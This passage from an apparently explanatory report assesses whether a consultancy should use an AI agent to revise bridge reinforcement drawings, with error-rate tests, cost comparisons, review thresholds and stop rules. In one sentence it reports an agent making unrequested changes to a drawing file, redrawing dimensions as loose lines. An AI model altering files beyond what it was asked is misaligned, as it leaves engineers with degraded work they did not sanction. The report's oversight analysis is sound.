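| Total wrong because of an earlier miscalculation | 6 |
| Old value left in place | 4 |
| Right value against the wrong bar | 2 |

With the assumed costs, a check saves more than it costs when the error rate is above 5/(0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.31 per cent. The agent's rate is 48 times that, so the intervention threshold requires an engineer to review every value.

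The test covered only ten revisions, but that is enough to justify this decision. If the 200 values were independent, the true error rate would probably lie between about 10 and 21 per cent. But errors tend to occur together on the same drawing, and an assumed correlation of 0.5 widens the range to about 5 to 37 per cent. Even 5 per cent is about 16 times the threshold of 0.31 per cent. To show that the rate was below the threshold, the consultancy would need about 960 independent values with no errors.

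### Why reviewing everything isn't enough

Reviewing 3,000 values a year would take 250 hours. A reviewer can check carefully for five hours a day, which is enough for 60 values, so each revision would take nearly two working days. The consultancy could find that time, but the reviewer would still miss a fifth of the errors.

| Per revision of 100 values | Technician | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the values | £600 | £0 |
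| Checking every value | £500 | £500 |
| Errors before review | 1 | 15 |
| Correcting the errors found | £8 | £120 |
| Expected loss from missed errors | £400 | £6,000 |
| Total | £1,508 | £6,620 |

The agent saves ten hours of a technician's time but adds £5,600 to the expected loss from missed errors, so it would cost more than the technician even if the supplier charged nothing for it. With full review, it would be cheaper than the technician only if its error rate were below about 2.5 per cent. Below 0.31 per cent, the review would cost more than it saves, although abutment reinforcement would still need one.

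A stop rule would not make the original scope acceptable either. Suppose the consultancy withdrew the agent after finding one wrong value on an issued drawing. With three missed errors expected per revision, the first revision would have about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one.

The head of bridge design, who owns the assessment, refuses the original scope. The bridge team may ask again if the supplier releases a substantially different version, but that version would need a new test on different drawings.

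### A narrower job for the agent

Of the 30 errors, 24 came from calculation, so the obvious change is to stop using the agent for calculation. An engineer enters the new dimensions in the spreadsheet, which lists the count, length and total for every bar. A technician redraws the concrete outline, and the agent only copies the listed values to the right places on the drawing. An engineer then compares every value with the list.

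Research on structural design supports letting conventional software do the calculations. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, language-model agents working without outside feedback produced designs that complied with the code 56.8 per cent of the time. Compliance rose to 98.6 per cent when a finite element program and a code checker tested the designs and returned the results to the agents. The paper also notes that recent studies are consistently negative about language models' ability to correct themselves, so asking the agent to check its own arithmetic would be a poor substitute for conventional software. But these results concern structural designs and don't show how reliably an agent copies numbers onto a drawing.

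The other six errors in the consultancy's test, 3 per cent of the values, could still occur. They should be easier to catch, because the engineer only has to compare two numbers. We assume that this comparison takes one minute per value and catches 95 per cent of the errors. It takes another two hours per revision to enter the dimensions and have a second engineer check them and the calculation.

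That second check is essential. If somebody enters a width of 11.2 metres instead of 12.1, the spreadsheet and the drawing will both have the wrong bars, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake. Someone who starts from the approved dimensions can catch it. Standards for Highways also requires the formal checker's analysis to be independent of the designer's, without any exchange of calculation sheets, so comparing the drawing with the spreadsheet would not meet that requirement.

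The fair comparison is now with a technician who types in the same listed values, at an assumed 1.5 minutes per value and the same 1 per cent error rate as before.

| Per revision of 100 values | Spreadsheet and technician | Spreadsheet and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entering and checking the dimensions | £120 | £120 |
| Placing the values | £150 | £0 |
| Comparing every value | £100 | £100 |
| Correcting the errors found | £10 | £29 |
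| Expected loss from missed errors | £100 | £300 |
| Total | £480 | £549 |

Both options cost about a third as much as the present method, but nearly all the saving comes from the spreadsheet, which would pay for itself within four revisions without any AI. The agent would beat the technician only if it misplaced fewer than about 2.4 per cent of the values.

### Tests before approval

The consultancy should test the spreadsheet first, since everything else depends on it. An engineer checks it against hand-calculated examples of every bar shape, including bars in skewed abutments and bars of the largest and smallest permitted dimensions. Because the same inputs always produce the same result, a few well-chosen examples for each formula can reveal most mistakes.

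For the agent, the consultancy could test 400 new values spread over as many drawings as possible and allow up to four placement errors. If the values are close to independent, four errors put the upper bound on the error rate at about 2.3 per cent, just below the break-even rate. Requiring no errors in 125 values would give a similar bound, but an agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent would fail that test about 70 per cent of the time.

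The test must also compare the drawing files before and after each run. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt a page as part of a set and kept only 26 of its 69 dimensions as dimension objects, redrawing the rest as loose lines. Such a drawing is harder to revise, even if its numbers are right. Any unrequested change to the file should count as a failure.

Finally, the consultancy has to check that reviewers really catch 95 per cent of placement errors. It could plant 100 errors, including pairs of bars with their lengths swapped. If the reviewers find 95, their true catch rate is probably between about 89 and 98 per cent.

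### The completed form

The RICS standard by Pullinger and Rowlands doesn't bind this consultancy, but the form includes several items that the standard requires, such as the alternatives, the consequences of error, the extent of testing and a review date. All figures, names and dates in the form are assumed.

| Entry | Original scope | Narrower scope |
|---|---|---|
| Decision scope | Calculate and draw revised abutment reinforcement; save drafts only | Copy calculated values onto draft drawings |
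| Excluded uses | Changes outside the Approval in Principle; issuing drawings | The same, and any calculation or redrawing of concrete |
| Alternatives | Technician; spreadsheet and technician | Spreadsheet and technician |
| Consequence of a missed error | £2,000 on average, from £200 before cutting to £50,000 after the pour; possible injury | The same |
| Main failure modes | Miscalculated lengths and counts; wrong totals | Old values left in place; values against the wrong bar; hidden changes to the file |
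| Data gaps | Training drawings unknown; few skewed abutments; technicians' error rate not measured | The same, and no separate test of placement |
| Test result | 30 errors in 200 values (15%) | None yet; 6 placement errors in the original test |
| Intervention threshold | Review every value | Compare every value with the calculation |
| Reviewer hours a year | 250 | 50 for comparison and 30 for checking dimensions and calculations |
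| Stop rule | One wrong value on an issued drawing | One wrong value on an issued drawing, one unrequested change, more than 10 placement errors in 500 values, or an untested update |
| Owner | Head of bridge design | Head of bridge design |
| Review date | When the supplier offers a substantially different version | 1 April 2027, or earlier if the stop rule applies |
| Decision | Refused | Not approved until the tests are complete |

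The limit of 10 errors in 500 values would stop an agent with a 1 per cent error rate only about once in 70 batches, but would almost always stop one with a 4 per cent error rate.

### How the four views judge the two versions

An engineer who relies on professional responsibility would object to signing the original version's drawings without a thorough check. Standards for Highways makes the designer responsible for the accuracy of every computer program used and for its validity in each application, and the designer could hardly vouch for an agent that gets 15 per cent of values wrong. The engineer could still use the agent for rough drafts and recalculate every value, since Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (Cortis and colleagues, 2026) treats AI output like any other external input. This view therefore doesn't rule out the original version, but having to recalculate every value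 removes most of the reason to use it.

The narrower version is much easier to sign for, because the engineer can trace each number on the drawing to a calculation. The drawings and bar schedules would still need the check that Standards for Highways requires. Another engineer from the same team may check the simplest structures, but more complex ones need a separate team, and the most complex need a separate organisation. Those who sign Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate* certify that they have used "reasonable professional skill and care". That claim would be hard to defend if they knew the agent's error rate and relied on a reviewer who misses one error in five.

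A firm that follows the RICS approach would refuse the original version because a spreadsheet is a more appropriate tool. It might refuse the narrower version for the same reason, even if the agent passed every test, unless the agent were cheaper or more accurate than the technician. The ACEC Research Institute advises engineering firms to build AI into their existing quality and risk processes, so the consultancy should keep the form with its other drawing checks instead of with its IT department.

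AI law treats the two versions almost the same. The EU's AI Act would not normally apply to an English consultancy working on an English bridge. If the same consultancy designed a bridge in Ireland, both versions would probably fall outside the high-risk list, because they are used for design and not for operating a road. Contract and negligence law would matter after a loss, when a court might ask why the consultancy had used an agent that failed its own test.

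Someone who relies on measured performance would reject the original version on the test result alone and withhold a decision on the narrower one. They would also want to measure the technicians' error rate. If technicians misplace 3 per cent of values instead of the assumed 1 per cent, the spreadsheet and technician cost about £699 per revision, and the agent is cheaper at £549.
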